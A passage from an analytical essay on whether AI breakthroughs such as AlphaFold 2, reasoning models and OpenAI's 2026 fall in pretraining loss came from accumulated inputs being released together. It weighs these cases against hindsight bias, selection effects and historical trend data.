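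The size of this jump depends almost entirely on which trend we use. AlphaFold 2 was decades ahead of the trend from the decade before 2016, but only about one year ahead of the trend from 2016 to 2018. The first AlphaFold was an intermediate step, but it came from the same company only two years earlier, so it gave biologists little time to adjust.

The data needed for AlphaFold 2 probably existed long before 2020. In 2022 the OpenFold project, which rebuilt AlphaFold 2 as open software, retrained it on about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the normal training set, and came close to the full version's accuracy. The Protein Data Bank had about 10,000 structures by around 2000, which suggests that the known structures were an overhang for many years. The experiment doesn't prove that someone with enough compute could have built AlphaFold 2 in 2000, because a sample from the modern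 archive may be more varied than the archive was then, and the network still needed the large sequence databases.

Others had access to structures and chips, so the missing input was mainly the method. The method works well with a tenth of the structures, so it looks more like a dominant breakthrough by the earlier test of combining a new input with old ones. But it might also have been the last needed input, since the sequence databases and fast chips had arrived only a few years before.

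### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first widely used reasoning models, in September 2024. They combined a strong base model (the result of pretraining) with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked. OpenAI had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO in 2017, and developers had applied it to language models for years, mostly with human ratings as the reward. Large public sets of mathematics problems with known answers existed by 2021. GPT-4, a plausible example of a strong enough base model, appeared in March 2023. When o1-preview was released, the algorithm had been available for about seven years, the problem sets for about three years and GPT-4 for about a year and a half.

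The base model was probably the last essential piece, because weaker models solved too few problems to learn from. A fourth input was enough compute to run models that write thousands of words before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more compute for answering and visible reasoning all arrived within the same few months, so its trends can't separate their effects.

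Pairs of closely related models give some idea of what the new training added. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, less than four weeks later. V3 scores 133.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and R1 scores 139.7. At the earlier estimate of 15 points for each factor of ten in compute, that difference matches the gain expected from about 2.8 times as much compute. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 model from July 2025, with and without reasoning, differ by 5.7 points. The first reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only one point higher than the original. These scores are uncertain by several points, so the gain could easily have been 50% smaller or larger.

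The first jump at the frontier was similar in size. o1-mini scored 136.6, compared with 130 for the best model three months earlier. Models without reasoning had been gaining 6 points a year, which puts o1-mini about eleven months ahead of the trend. The full o1 model scored 142.7 in December, about nineteen months ahead.

After the jump, the rate of progress increased too. Epoch has measured the increase in several ways:

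| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Index, models without and with reasoning | 6 points a year | 14 points a year |
| Index, all leading models, break in April 2024 | 8 points a year | 15 points a year |
| Time horizon, break in October 2024 | | 40% faster |

The break in April 2024 came five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, but reasoning models could still have caused the acceleration. Epoch AI says the timing only roughly coincides with reasoning models, and a fitted line with a single bend tends to bend early if the data contain a jump as well as a change in slope. Epoch AI also warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and these affect the estimated rate before the break.

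The acceleration may not extend to everything that models do. In its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found it on the index, the time horizon and a collection of mathematics tests, but not on a fourth measure, WeirdML. The first three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement among unrelated measures would be. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to write working code for unusual machine-learning tasks, without outside tools. Epoch suggested that developers hadn't trained models for such restricted conditions, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. If the difference is real, the checkable problems led to gains mainly in the subjects they covered.

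A release with constant factors should produce one jump, after which progress returns to its old rate, so the steeper trend needs another explanation. Developers may have started with so little reinforcement learning that they could multiply the compute they used for it much faster than they could multiply pretraining compute. If so, they would have been releasing the overhang gradually, and the extra speed should fade once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the training budget.

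### Did OpenAI and Anthropic release the same overhang at different times?

Companies with the same inputs available could put them to use in different years. In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, that this happened with reasoning models. By this account, OpenAI's models accounted for almost all of the acceleration in 2024 and Anthropic's showed none, but Anthropic had a similar acceleration in late 2025. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once. If the whole industry's rate had doubled twice, progress would have become four times as fast. The 2025 acceleration might then be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning reaching Anthropic a year later.

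Epoch's scores allow a rough check. The next table gives the average yearly rise in each company's best score, calculated from the first and last model in each period.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2024 | 2 points a year | 11 points a year |
| Mid-2024 to autumn 2025 | 18 points a year | 13 points a year |
| Autumn 2025 to spring 2026 | 21 points a year | 22 points a year |

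The pattern supports nostalgebraist's claim about timing. OpenAI's big change came in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. The size of OpenAI's change is much less certain because it depends on GPT-4's 2023 score, which could be about five points too high. If it is, OpenAI's early rate would be about 6 points a year instead of 2.

The result also depends on how we treat the jump to o1-mini in 2024, which OpenAI's rate of 18 points a year includes. If we count only from o1-mini onward, OpenAI gained 13 points a year until autumn 2025 and 21 after that. By that count, OpenAI also sped up in late 2025, a year after the jump.

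Anthropic's history has a similar complication. Its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, five months after o1-preview, and scored 7.5 points above the company's best model from October 2024. Progress then slowed to under 9 points a year until September 2025. Since Anthropic had already been using reinforcement learning for months, the method could have caused the acceleration in late 2025 only through a large increase in its scale.

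The main rival explanation is that AI systems had begun to speed up AI research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and examining internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The factor was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably influenced its start in late 2025.

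Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's account and considers the acceleration obvious. nostalgebraist objects that nobody credited AI assistance with OpenAI's similar acceleration in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much. This is a reasonable argument against assuming that Anthropic's acceleration began for a new reason, though both explanations could be partly right. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

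If companies release the same overhang at different times, the industry's best score doesn't show all of their gains. The first company to succeed raises that score, while others can make equally large gains that don't affect it until they exceed it. The lead can be short. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release, but o1 led for only a little over three months. Competitors evidently already had most of the inputs they needed.

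### The four cases compared

None of these cases had all its inputs first become available in the same year. The inputs appeared over about six years for reasoning models and almost fifty for AlphaFold 2, counting from the founding of the Protein Data Bank. The model in which a late input completes a set therefore fits these cases much better than the model in which independent breakthroughs happen to coincide. Most of the older inputs were also in partial use before the last one arrived, as convolutional networks were in banks, so the final release added less. The rapid fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 may be a fifth case.

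| Case | When the inputs became available | Wait before the release | Jump ahead of the earlier trend | Intermediate steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Convolutional networks, late 1980s; programmable graphics chips, 2007; ImageNet, 2009 | More than 20 years; 5 years; 3 years | 3 to 6 years, or 8 to 13 if the trend includes the older methods' lack of progress in 2012 | Digit recognition in 2010 and four contest wins in 2011, but none on ImageNet |
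| Large language models, 2020 | Web text, from 2008; Transformer and accelerators, 2017 | 12 years; 3 years each | About 1.5 years on LAMBADA, or 3.5 with examples in the prompt | Many, including GPT, GPT-2 and models from Nvidia, Google and Microsoft |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Protein structures, from 1971, with about 10,000 by 2000; Transformer-style attention and accelerators, 2017 | About 20 years for the first 10,000 structures; 3 years each for the others | About 1 year against 2016–2018; decades against the ten years before 2016 | The first AlphaFold, in 2018 |
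| Reasoning models, 2024 | PPO, 2017; large sets of checkable problems, 2021; strong base models, 2023 | 7 years; 3 years; 1.5 years | About 11 months for o1-mini and 19 months for o1, followed by a roughly doubled rate | Few in public before o1-preview; competitors followed within months |

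## OpenAI's 2026 fall in pretraining loss as a possible joint release

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 (2022). AI companies rarely release such figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but he wants developers to base shared safety standards partly on pretraining loss.

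OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code, which a model is unlikely to have memorized because it isn't public. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on remarks by the team that built the model, quotes a team member who called the codebase their best test of this kind.

The figures cover 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two joined straight lines to them, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since put the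 acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

Under standard scaling laws, by contrast, steady growth in compute should produce smaller falls in loss each year as the reducible loss shrinks.

At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.117 in the nine months from the break to the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. At the old rate that would have taken 5.3 years, so OpenAI was about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend, within AlexNet's range of three to six years. But the earlier trend was unusually flat. The loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. Over the four years since GPT-3.5, the loss fell by an average of about 0.047 a year. A company improving steadily at that rate would have reached the same loss in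 November 2026 without any jump.

### Two years of research in one model

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong member gw (2026) explains the fall as a joint release. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding ordinary improvements and its supply of compute grew. Once it had solved its pretraining problems, it used the accumulated improvements and compute together in a few quick increases in scale. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but considers it the default explanation and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

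Such coincidences are likely in pretraining. Developers can keep improving the post-training of a finished base model, but most improvements to pretraining have to wait for the next big run. If that run comes two years late, two years of improvements come into use together, even if researchers found them at a steady pace. A limit on pretraining could have the same effect. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic has warned that companies could use the time under such a limit to find better ways to train models.

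The long flat stretch in OpenAI's own data is the strongest support for gw's account. The one exception is GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. In *GPT 4.5*, the team says that by convention each whole number in a GPT model's name stands for a hundredfold increase in scale, so half a number would be about tenfold. OpenAI therefore completed at least one much larger run during the supposed two years of failure. Its next models went back to a higher loss, perhaps because such a large model was expensive to run.

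gw also relies on a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about a model with the code name Spud. In an interview with Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he called Spud a new base model containing "maybe two years worth of research". gw dates the remark to about March 2026, eight months before OpenAI released the loss data, so Brockman wasn't trying to explain the curve. But he was promoting an unreleased model, and he didn't say how much of the research had been waiting. Any base model that replaces a two-year-old one could contain two years of research. He also described Spud as one step in a process that moves faster and faster, which sounds less like the release of a backlog.

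Spud may also account for only part of the fall. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, according to Don't Worry About the Vase, and GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. If Spud became GPT-5.5, as the order of releases suggests, then the improvement started before Spud, Spud only returned the loss to its level of a year earlier, and the fall below that level came with later models.

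Brockman gave a plausible reason for the delay. He had spent most of the previous 18 months on chip infrastructure and on helping the teams that build training software scale up for big runs. If these engineering problems delayed the runs, OpenAI could have had good methods that it couldn't yet use at full scale.

There is less evidence that compute was idle. In the same interview, Brockman said OpenAI didn't have enough compute even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* reports that the company decided to close its video app, Sora, partly to free compute for Spud. The chips were apparently already in use. Moving them to pretraining would lower the loss, but OpenAI would have to give up other work, which it wouldn't have to do if the chips were idle.

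gw's timing works, though it involves a guess. From the labels on OpenAI's chart, gw inferred that the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months after Spud. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, which leaves enough time for one full run after Spud, or several that overlap.

### Is the backlog the right size?

Suppose OpenAI missed two years in which pretraining compute grew by a factor of 4.5 a year and gains from better methods grew by a factor of 3 a year. Catching up would give it about 20 times the compute and a ninefold gain from methods, or roughly 180 times the effective compute if the gains multiply.

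The factor needed to explain the fall depends on R, the reducible loss before it, and on the exponent α of the scaling law:

factor = (1 − 0.117/R)^(−1/α)

With R = 1 and an exponent of 0.15, close to that of the original Chinchilla law, the factor is only 2.3. With R = 0.5 and the illustrative exponent of 0.05 from earlier sections, the factor is about 210. The assumed backlog is large enough in nearly all of this range, but over much of it the compute alone would also be enough, and so would the methods alone. We therefore can't tell from the size of the fall whether several inputs came into use together.

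In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same graph with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis. If larger runs alone caused the fall, the new models should lie on the same curve as the old ones. A better method would shift the curve to the left if its gain is the same at every scale, and make the curve steeper if its gain grows with scale. OpenAI could also train one model with the old recipe at the new scale and another with the new recipe at the old scale, which would show how much scale and recipe each contributed and whether their gains multiplied.

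### A jump in loss without a jump in capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no break in early 2026, according to Techkoll. Neither does METR's own index, which it used in its latest survey of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's score on Epoch's index rose by 16 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 15 points a year, almost exactly the industry's rate since 2024.

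In the largest version of the joint-release explanation, effective compute grew 180-fold. At 15 points for each factor of ten, that should have added about 34 points on top of ordinary progress. The whole rise was less than half of that, so either the release was much smaller or gains from other sources shrank at the same time.

In 2024 and 2025, by contrast, capability rose while pretraining loss stayed about the same. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. By the earlier conversion, a 22-point gain is equivalent to using about 30 times the compute. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning because it is measured before that stage begins.

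A METR research note of 5 December suggests why the two measures diverge. As Techkoll describes it, models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that uses a long answer well can try several approaches to a problem and correct its mistakes, even if its base model is no better at predicting the next word. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so they reflect both abilities. METR thinks the balance between the two has varied among OpenAI's models over time.

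This explains well why capability could rise in 2024 while the loss stayed flat. For 2026 it also requires gains from using output tokens to have slowed, by coincidence, by about as much as gains from pretraining increased. dprkay (2026) raises another possibility in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts about METR's data on Anthropic. People design new benchmarks in response to the latest models, and developers train models in response to benchmarks, which might push an index like Epoch's toward a straight line. A real jump could then be hard to see.

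### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and data was described earlier, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. On 4 December 2026, he published Anthropic's pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in response to OpenAI's release. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but that METR finds the change less clear than at OpenAI. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

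That fits gw's account, since a company that never stopped improving its pretraining has less of a backlog to release. But delays at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster. If that smaller acceleration is real, something the two companies share, such as better chips or AI assistance, probably contributed to the faster fall at both. The two companies used different test data, so one can compare the shapes of their loss curves but not the values.

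### AI that speeds up AI research

The best evidence for AI assistance also comes from Anthropic, where METR attributed most of the current doubling in the pace of progress to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. Methods are only one source of effective compute, so they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because ideas become harder to find. Anthropic staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

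The same reasoning suggests that AI assistance alone can't easily explain OpenAI's curve. If the loss falls in proportion to growth in the logarithm of effective compute, a sevenfold acceleration would require researchers to work at least 49 times as fast. Even a fourfold acceleration, the lower end of METR's revised range, would require them to work at least 16 times as fast. The required speed-up is more believable if the old rate was unusually low. If OpenAI's loss would normally have fallen by 0.05 a year, the acceleration is about threefold, and researchers would need to work at least ten times as fast. So AI assistance is a better explanation if we accept gw's claim that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled.

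More compute for experiments may also have contributed to the fall. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their ideas. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from 80% to less than half.

Timing is another difficulty. dprkay guesses that a better method takes three to six months to show up in pretraining. If that is right, AI would have had to speed up OpenAI's research considerably by the autumn of 2025 to cause a break in February 2026.

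### Could the test itself be responsible?

OpenAI's test consists entirely of code. Raschka notes that developers still have to work out how much code to include in the training text. A model trained on more code should predict OpenAI's code better, even if it predicts nothing else better. If AI systems wrote some of the test code, newer models might also predict it better because they have trained on similar code. The sample is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has raised the concern that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase considers this possible but doubts it.

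OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its figures may not correct for this. If the new method splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the whole text equally well would have a higher loss per token, for example 0.63 instead of 0.60. That increase is larger than a year's fall at the old rate, so the change could have hidden real progress in 2024 and made the later break in the trend look sharper. It can't explain the rapid fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

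### What would happen in 2027

The explanations differ most in how long the rapid fall should last. If it comes from using up a backlog, it should slow once the backlog runs out, but it need not slow if AI has made the research process faster. Pachocki thinks AI could bring a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027.

| Explanation | OpenAI's loss in 2027 | Other evidence to look for |
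|---|---|---|
| Stored research and compute | Falls fast until OpenAI has caught up, then returns to its normal rate | Companies that never stalled show no similar slowdown |
| AI speeding up research | Keeps falling fast, or speeds up | Similar acceleration at other companies with equally capable AI |
| Method with a steeper scaling law | Keeps falling fast while compute grows | Each factor of ten in compute cuts the loss by more than it used to |
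| Larger runs alone | Falls fast until OpenAI has no more compute to move into pretraining | The old recipe does equally well at the new scale |
| Effects of the test code | Could go either way | A much smaller fall on other kinds of text |

The date when a backlog should run out depends on how fast loss normally falls. Suppose OpenAI's loss would have fallen by 0.05 a year without the delays. By February 2026, it was then about 0.09 above that trend. Falling at 0.156 a year, it closes the gap by 0.106 a year and reaches the trend after ten months, in December 2026. If the normal rate is 0.06, it reaches the trend in the middle of 2027, and if the rate is 0.08, only in the summer of 2028. A rapid fall throughout 2027 would therefore be strong evidence against a backlog if the normal rate is 0.05, but hardly any evidence if it is 0.08.

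OpenAI's unreleased model has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the fall hadn't stopped by November. A slowdown in 2027 would support gw's account, but it would also be consistent with larger runs alone having caused the fall. If AI assistance grows while the backlog shrinks, the loss could keep falling at the same rate for a different reason.

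## How hindsight and selection produce stories of convergence

gw explained OpenAI's loss curve as a joint release only after OpenAI had published it. The convergence stories about AlexNet and other AI successes also came afterwards, when everyone knew how things had turned out. Three errors can make such stories look better supported than they are. People who know an outcome tend to think it was predictable, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Combinations that fail rarely get a history, so the record consists mostly of survivors. And every success depended on so many inputs that a narrator can nearly always find a few that arrived just before it.

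### The same facts can explain opposite outcomes

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original 1975 paper, describes the classic experiment on hindsight bias. Students at Israeli universities read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between British and Gurkha forces that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible endings without knowing which had happened. Four other groups read the same passage with an extra sentence that presented one of the endings as the true one, which was false for three of those groups.

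Students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while students who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave that ending 38%, compared with 21% among those who didn't know the ending. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, students found an ending more likely if they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, students tried to answer as if they didn't know the ending, but they still overestimated how much they would have foreseen.

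The ending also changed which facts seemed important. According to the passage, British officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats. On a seven-point scale, students rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 if they thought the British had won, 4.1 if they thought the Gurkhas had won and 4.3 if they didn't know. A historian of AI is in a similar position. Nvidia's release of CUDA in 2007 looks like a turning point once we know that neural networks won the ImageNet contest. In 2010, when CUDA downloads were falling and other methods were winning, a historian could easily have left it out.

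Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success with 890 participants and two failures. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between foresight and hindsight. The pooled effect across all its comparisons was 0.12 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the successful replication. The two failures may report the same experiment, since both added questions about depression and described the result in nearly the same words. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler's *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (2022) found the bias in both standard experimental designs.

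Hindsight bias may affect written histories less than individual judgments. Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2017), in *Biases in the production and reception of collective knowledge*, compared Wikipedia articles from before and after a range of events. Most showed no hindsight bias, but those about disasters clearly did, and readers of biased articles picked up the bias. AI breakthroughs aren't disasters in this sense, so the laboratory figures probably exaggerate how much hindsight bias distorts histories of them. The other two errors are harder to avoid, because a historian can make them without misjudging any probability.

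### Combinations that looked ready and disappointed

In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build a new kind of computer for AI. Its goal, quoted in Shapiro (1992), was to develop hardware and software together for the main computer applications of the following decade. The project used logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Engineers designed parallel computers to run logic programs, including one with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the cost at 54 billion yen, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

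According to Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project*, customers in Japan and abroad ignored the result even though the government gave the software away. Ordinary computers eventually became faster than the project's specialised ones. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) object in *Japan's technology policy* that commercial success was never the aim, because the government was paying for basic research. That is a reasonable defence of the spending, but the main applications of the 1990s didn't run on logic-programming machines, so the project also missed the goal that Shapiro quotes.

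If the project had succeeded, a story of convergence would have been easy to write. Logic programming dated from the early 1970s, parallel hardware was becoming practical in the 1980s, and companies had begun to pay for programs that contained experts' knowledge. The project is an imperfect counterexample, though, because its engineers had to build much of the hardware themselves, so they were trying to create inputs as well as combine them.

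A closer match is the large network that Stanford researchers trained on graphics chips in 2009, which didn't transform image recognition. Today that work looks like a step toward AlexNet, but if neural networks had never won the ImageNet contest, the same work would look like a failed convergence.

Grace describes another, older example, the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it. There were never enough passengers for the route to Asia it was designed for, it ran at a loss for years, and nobody built a bigger ship for about forty years. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, took 16 hours to transmit a 98-word message and failed after about a month. The next working cable took another eight years, mostly because few people would support it.

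The *Great Eastern* laid that second cable, but Grace doubts that the project strictly needed such a large ship, since the 1858 cable had been laid without it. One could still easily explain the second cable's success as the convergence of a giant ship with a better cable. That story is more plausible because the second cable was about twice as heavy as the first.

We can't calculate a failure rate from these examples, because they are failures that people remember for being expensive, famous or later useful. If a small laboratory tried a promising combination for three months and gave up, there is probably no record of it.

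### Choosing the ingredients afterwards

AlexNet combined old and new inputs, so how we describe it depends on which ones we count. It looks like the release of a long-standing overhang if we list convolutional networks, CUDA and ImageNet, but like the sudden arrival of several new inputs if we list the particular graphics card, activation function and dropout method that the Toronto team used.

Suppose a success depended on 20 inputs, each released at a random time in the previous 20 years. If somebody names three of them in advance, the chance that all three arrived in the last three years is 0.15³, or about 0.3%. The chance that any three or more of the 20 did so is about 60%. A narrator who picks the inputs afterwards can therefore find a convergence in most such successes, even with every date correct.

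### Did new datasets trigger the breakthroughs?

In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016), the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross compared the ages of the algorithms and datasets behind six well-known successes.

| Success | Algorithm and its age | Dataset and its age |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 10 years | *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts read aloud, 3 years |
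| Deep Blue, 1997 | NegaScout search, 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 years |
| Google's translation program, 2005 | Statistical translation, 17 years | Web and news pages, under 1 year |
| IBM's quiz program Watson, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 20 years | Wikipedia and other texts, 1 year |
| GoogLeNet (image recognition), 2014 | Convolutional network, 25 years | ImageNet, 4 years |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | Q-learning, 23 years | Collection of Atari games, 2 years |
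| **Average** | **18 years** | **Under 3 years** |

Wissner-Gross suggested that a shortage of good data might have held AI back more than a shortage of algorithms. If so, producing datasets could bring breakthroughs ten times faster than working on algorithms alone.

The ages depend on an inconsistent dating rule. Wissner-Gross dated each algorithm from the first publication of its general type, but he dated some datasets from the version the team used. Watson's texts count as one year old because their latest update was the year before, although they included Wikipedia, which began in 2001. Google introduced GoogLeNet's design in 2014, and DeepMind published its version of Q-learning in 2013. Using those three dates, the average age becomes 10.5 years for algorithms and 4.2 for datasets, and the gap shrinks from nearly sevenfold to 2.5-fold.

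Even the original gap could appear without datasets triggering breakthroughs. Suppose new datasets come out every three years on average and new types of algorithm every 18 years, both at random moments. Suppose also that breakthroughs happen at random moments, for unrelated reasons, and that each team uses the latest dataset and type of algorithm. At the time of a breakthrough, the dataset will then be three years old on average and the algorithm 18 years old. The gap may therefore just reflect that people replace datasets more often than they invent new types of algorithm.

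Sometimes the dataset also defines the achievement. The Atari collection was both the training material and the test, so nobody could have reached human level on it before it existed. A team may also build a dataset because it thinks a problem is nearly solved, in which case the prospect of a breakthrough led to the dataset.

The comparison leaves out hardware. IBM designed new chess chips for the 1997 version of Deep Blue, so by the same reasoning the chips were a more likely trigger than the six-year-old collection of games. The age of the search algorithm doesn't rule out methods as the bottleneck. As the example at the start showed, modern chess software running on a 1994 PC can match Deep Blue, so better methods could have produced the same result with far less hardware.

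Most importantly, the table lists only successes, so it can't show whether datasets trigger breakthroughs. For that, we would need to know how many comparable datasets appeared over the same period, including those that had no such effect. Six successes out of eight would be a rate of 75%, but six out of 120 would be only 5%, which might be no better than the rate in fields without a new dataset.

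Wissner-Gross also made a forecast, which is better evidence because he couldn't have known the outcome. He thought that, with the right training data, existing algorithms and hardware might already be enough for machines to write long compositions at a human level, take standardized exams or pass the Turing test within a few years. Language models were passing many such exams by 2023, but they used much larger training runs and the Transformer, which Google published the year after his forecast. By the earlier extrapolation from small models, reaching the same loss with the older LSTM design would have taken hundreds of times as much compute. So although he was right about what machines would soon do, data probably wasn't the only thing missing.

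The later cases also don't follow his pattern consistently. Much of the data for large language models and AlphaFold 2 was many years older than the Transformer. These cases could be made to fit by dating the data from the final cleaned collection each team used, but that would again mean choosing the dates after seeing the results.

### Starting from trends

Measuring a whole trend and looking for jumps in it can reduce these errors. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers updated until 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs.

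Twenty of the trends had at least one jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress. Twelve, or 32%, had a jump of more than a century that also stood out clearly from the earlier data. Such jumps made up only 1.4% of new data points, but on average they accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

The researchers still relied partly on stories, because they chose technologies in which somebody already suspected a jump. They therefore describe their rates as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey, counted "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author assumed that a third of these would meet the stricter standard, which would give a rate of 8% instead of 32%.

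The table lists the ten events behind the clear jumps of more than a century, with the reasons that Grace suggests.

| Event | Years ahead of trend | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Over 1,000 | Unclear, but much taller pyramids soon followed |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | About 2,100 | Electric signals replaced ships |
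| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | About 1,300 | The same, after the first cable failed |
| Paris Gun, First World War | About 230 | Germany wanted range to frighten Parisians, at the expense of accuracy |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | About 350 | Aircraft finally had enough range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Over 100 | A very busy crossing and a new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | About 7,000 | New physics, huge spending and a minimum amount of material |
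| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | About 500 | A missile needs great speed to go that far |
| High-temperature superconductor, 1987 | 140 | A new class of materials |

None of these is a clear case of several idle inputs coming into use together. The Atlantic flight comes closest. Aircraft had been getting faster for sixteen years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean because they couldn't fly far enough. Once they could, the record reflected all those gains in speed at once. This is the last-ingredient mechanism, with range as the missing ingredient. The Paris Gun may have been an overhang too, since Grace suggests that engineers could have built such a gun earlier but had no reason to.

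The sizes of these jumps are more reliable than the explanations for them. The explanations are informal guesses about events whose outcome was known, so they could contain the same errors as the stories about AI. For example, a different writer could describe nuclear weapons as the convergence of new physics, wartime money and industrial capacity.

Grace also found that 15 of the 38 trends changed speed sharply, and that in 14 of those 15, at least one of these changes coincided with a jump. So the faster progress that followed the first reasoning models is less unusual than it may seem.

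### Looking for catch-up after a pause

Jeffrey Heninger searched for overhangs more directly in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). A law that stopped AI development for five years while chips kept improving could create an overhang, and developers might make up the lost progress very quickly afterwards. Heninger looked for other technologies where something external stopped progress while an important input kept improving, and progress then returned rapidly to its old trend. He examined several hundred graphs and concluded that there were no good examples.

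The closest case was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted its steady rise in 1939, and significant progress didn't resume until 1963. In the meantime, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers couldn't get them until the late 1950s. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and the record then rose extremely fast for two years, but it didn't quite reach the old trend before progress paused again. Heninger notes that few people put much money into the record, so a more valuable technology might have adopted jet engines sooner and more smoothly.

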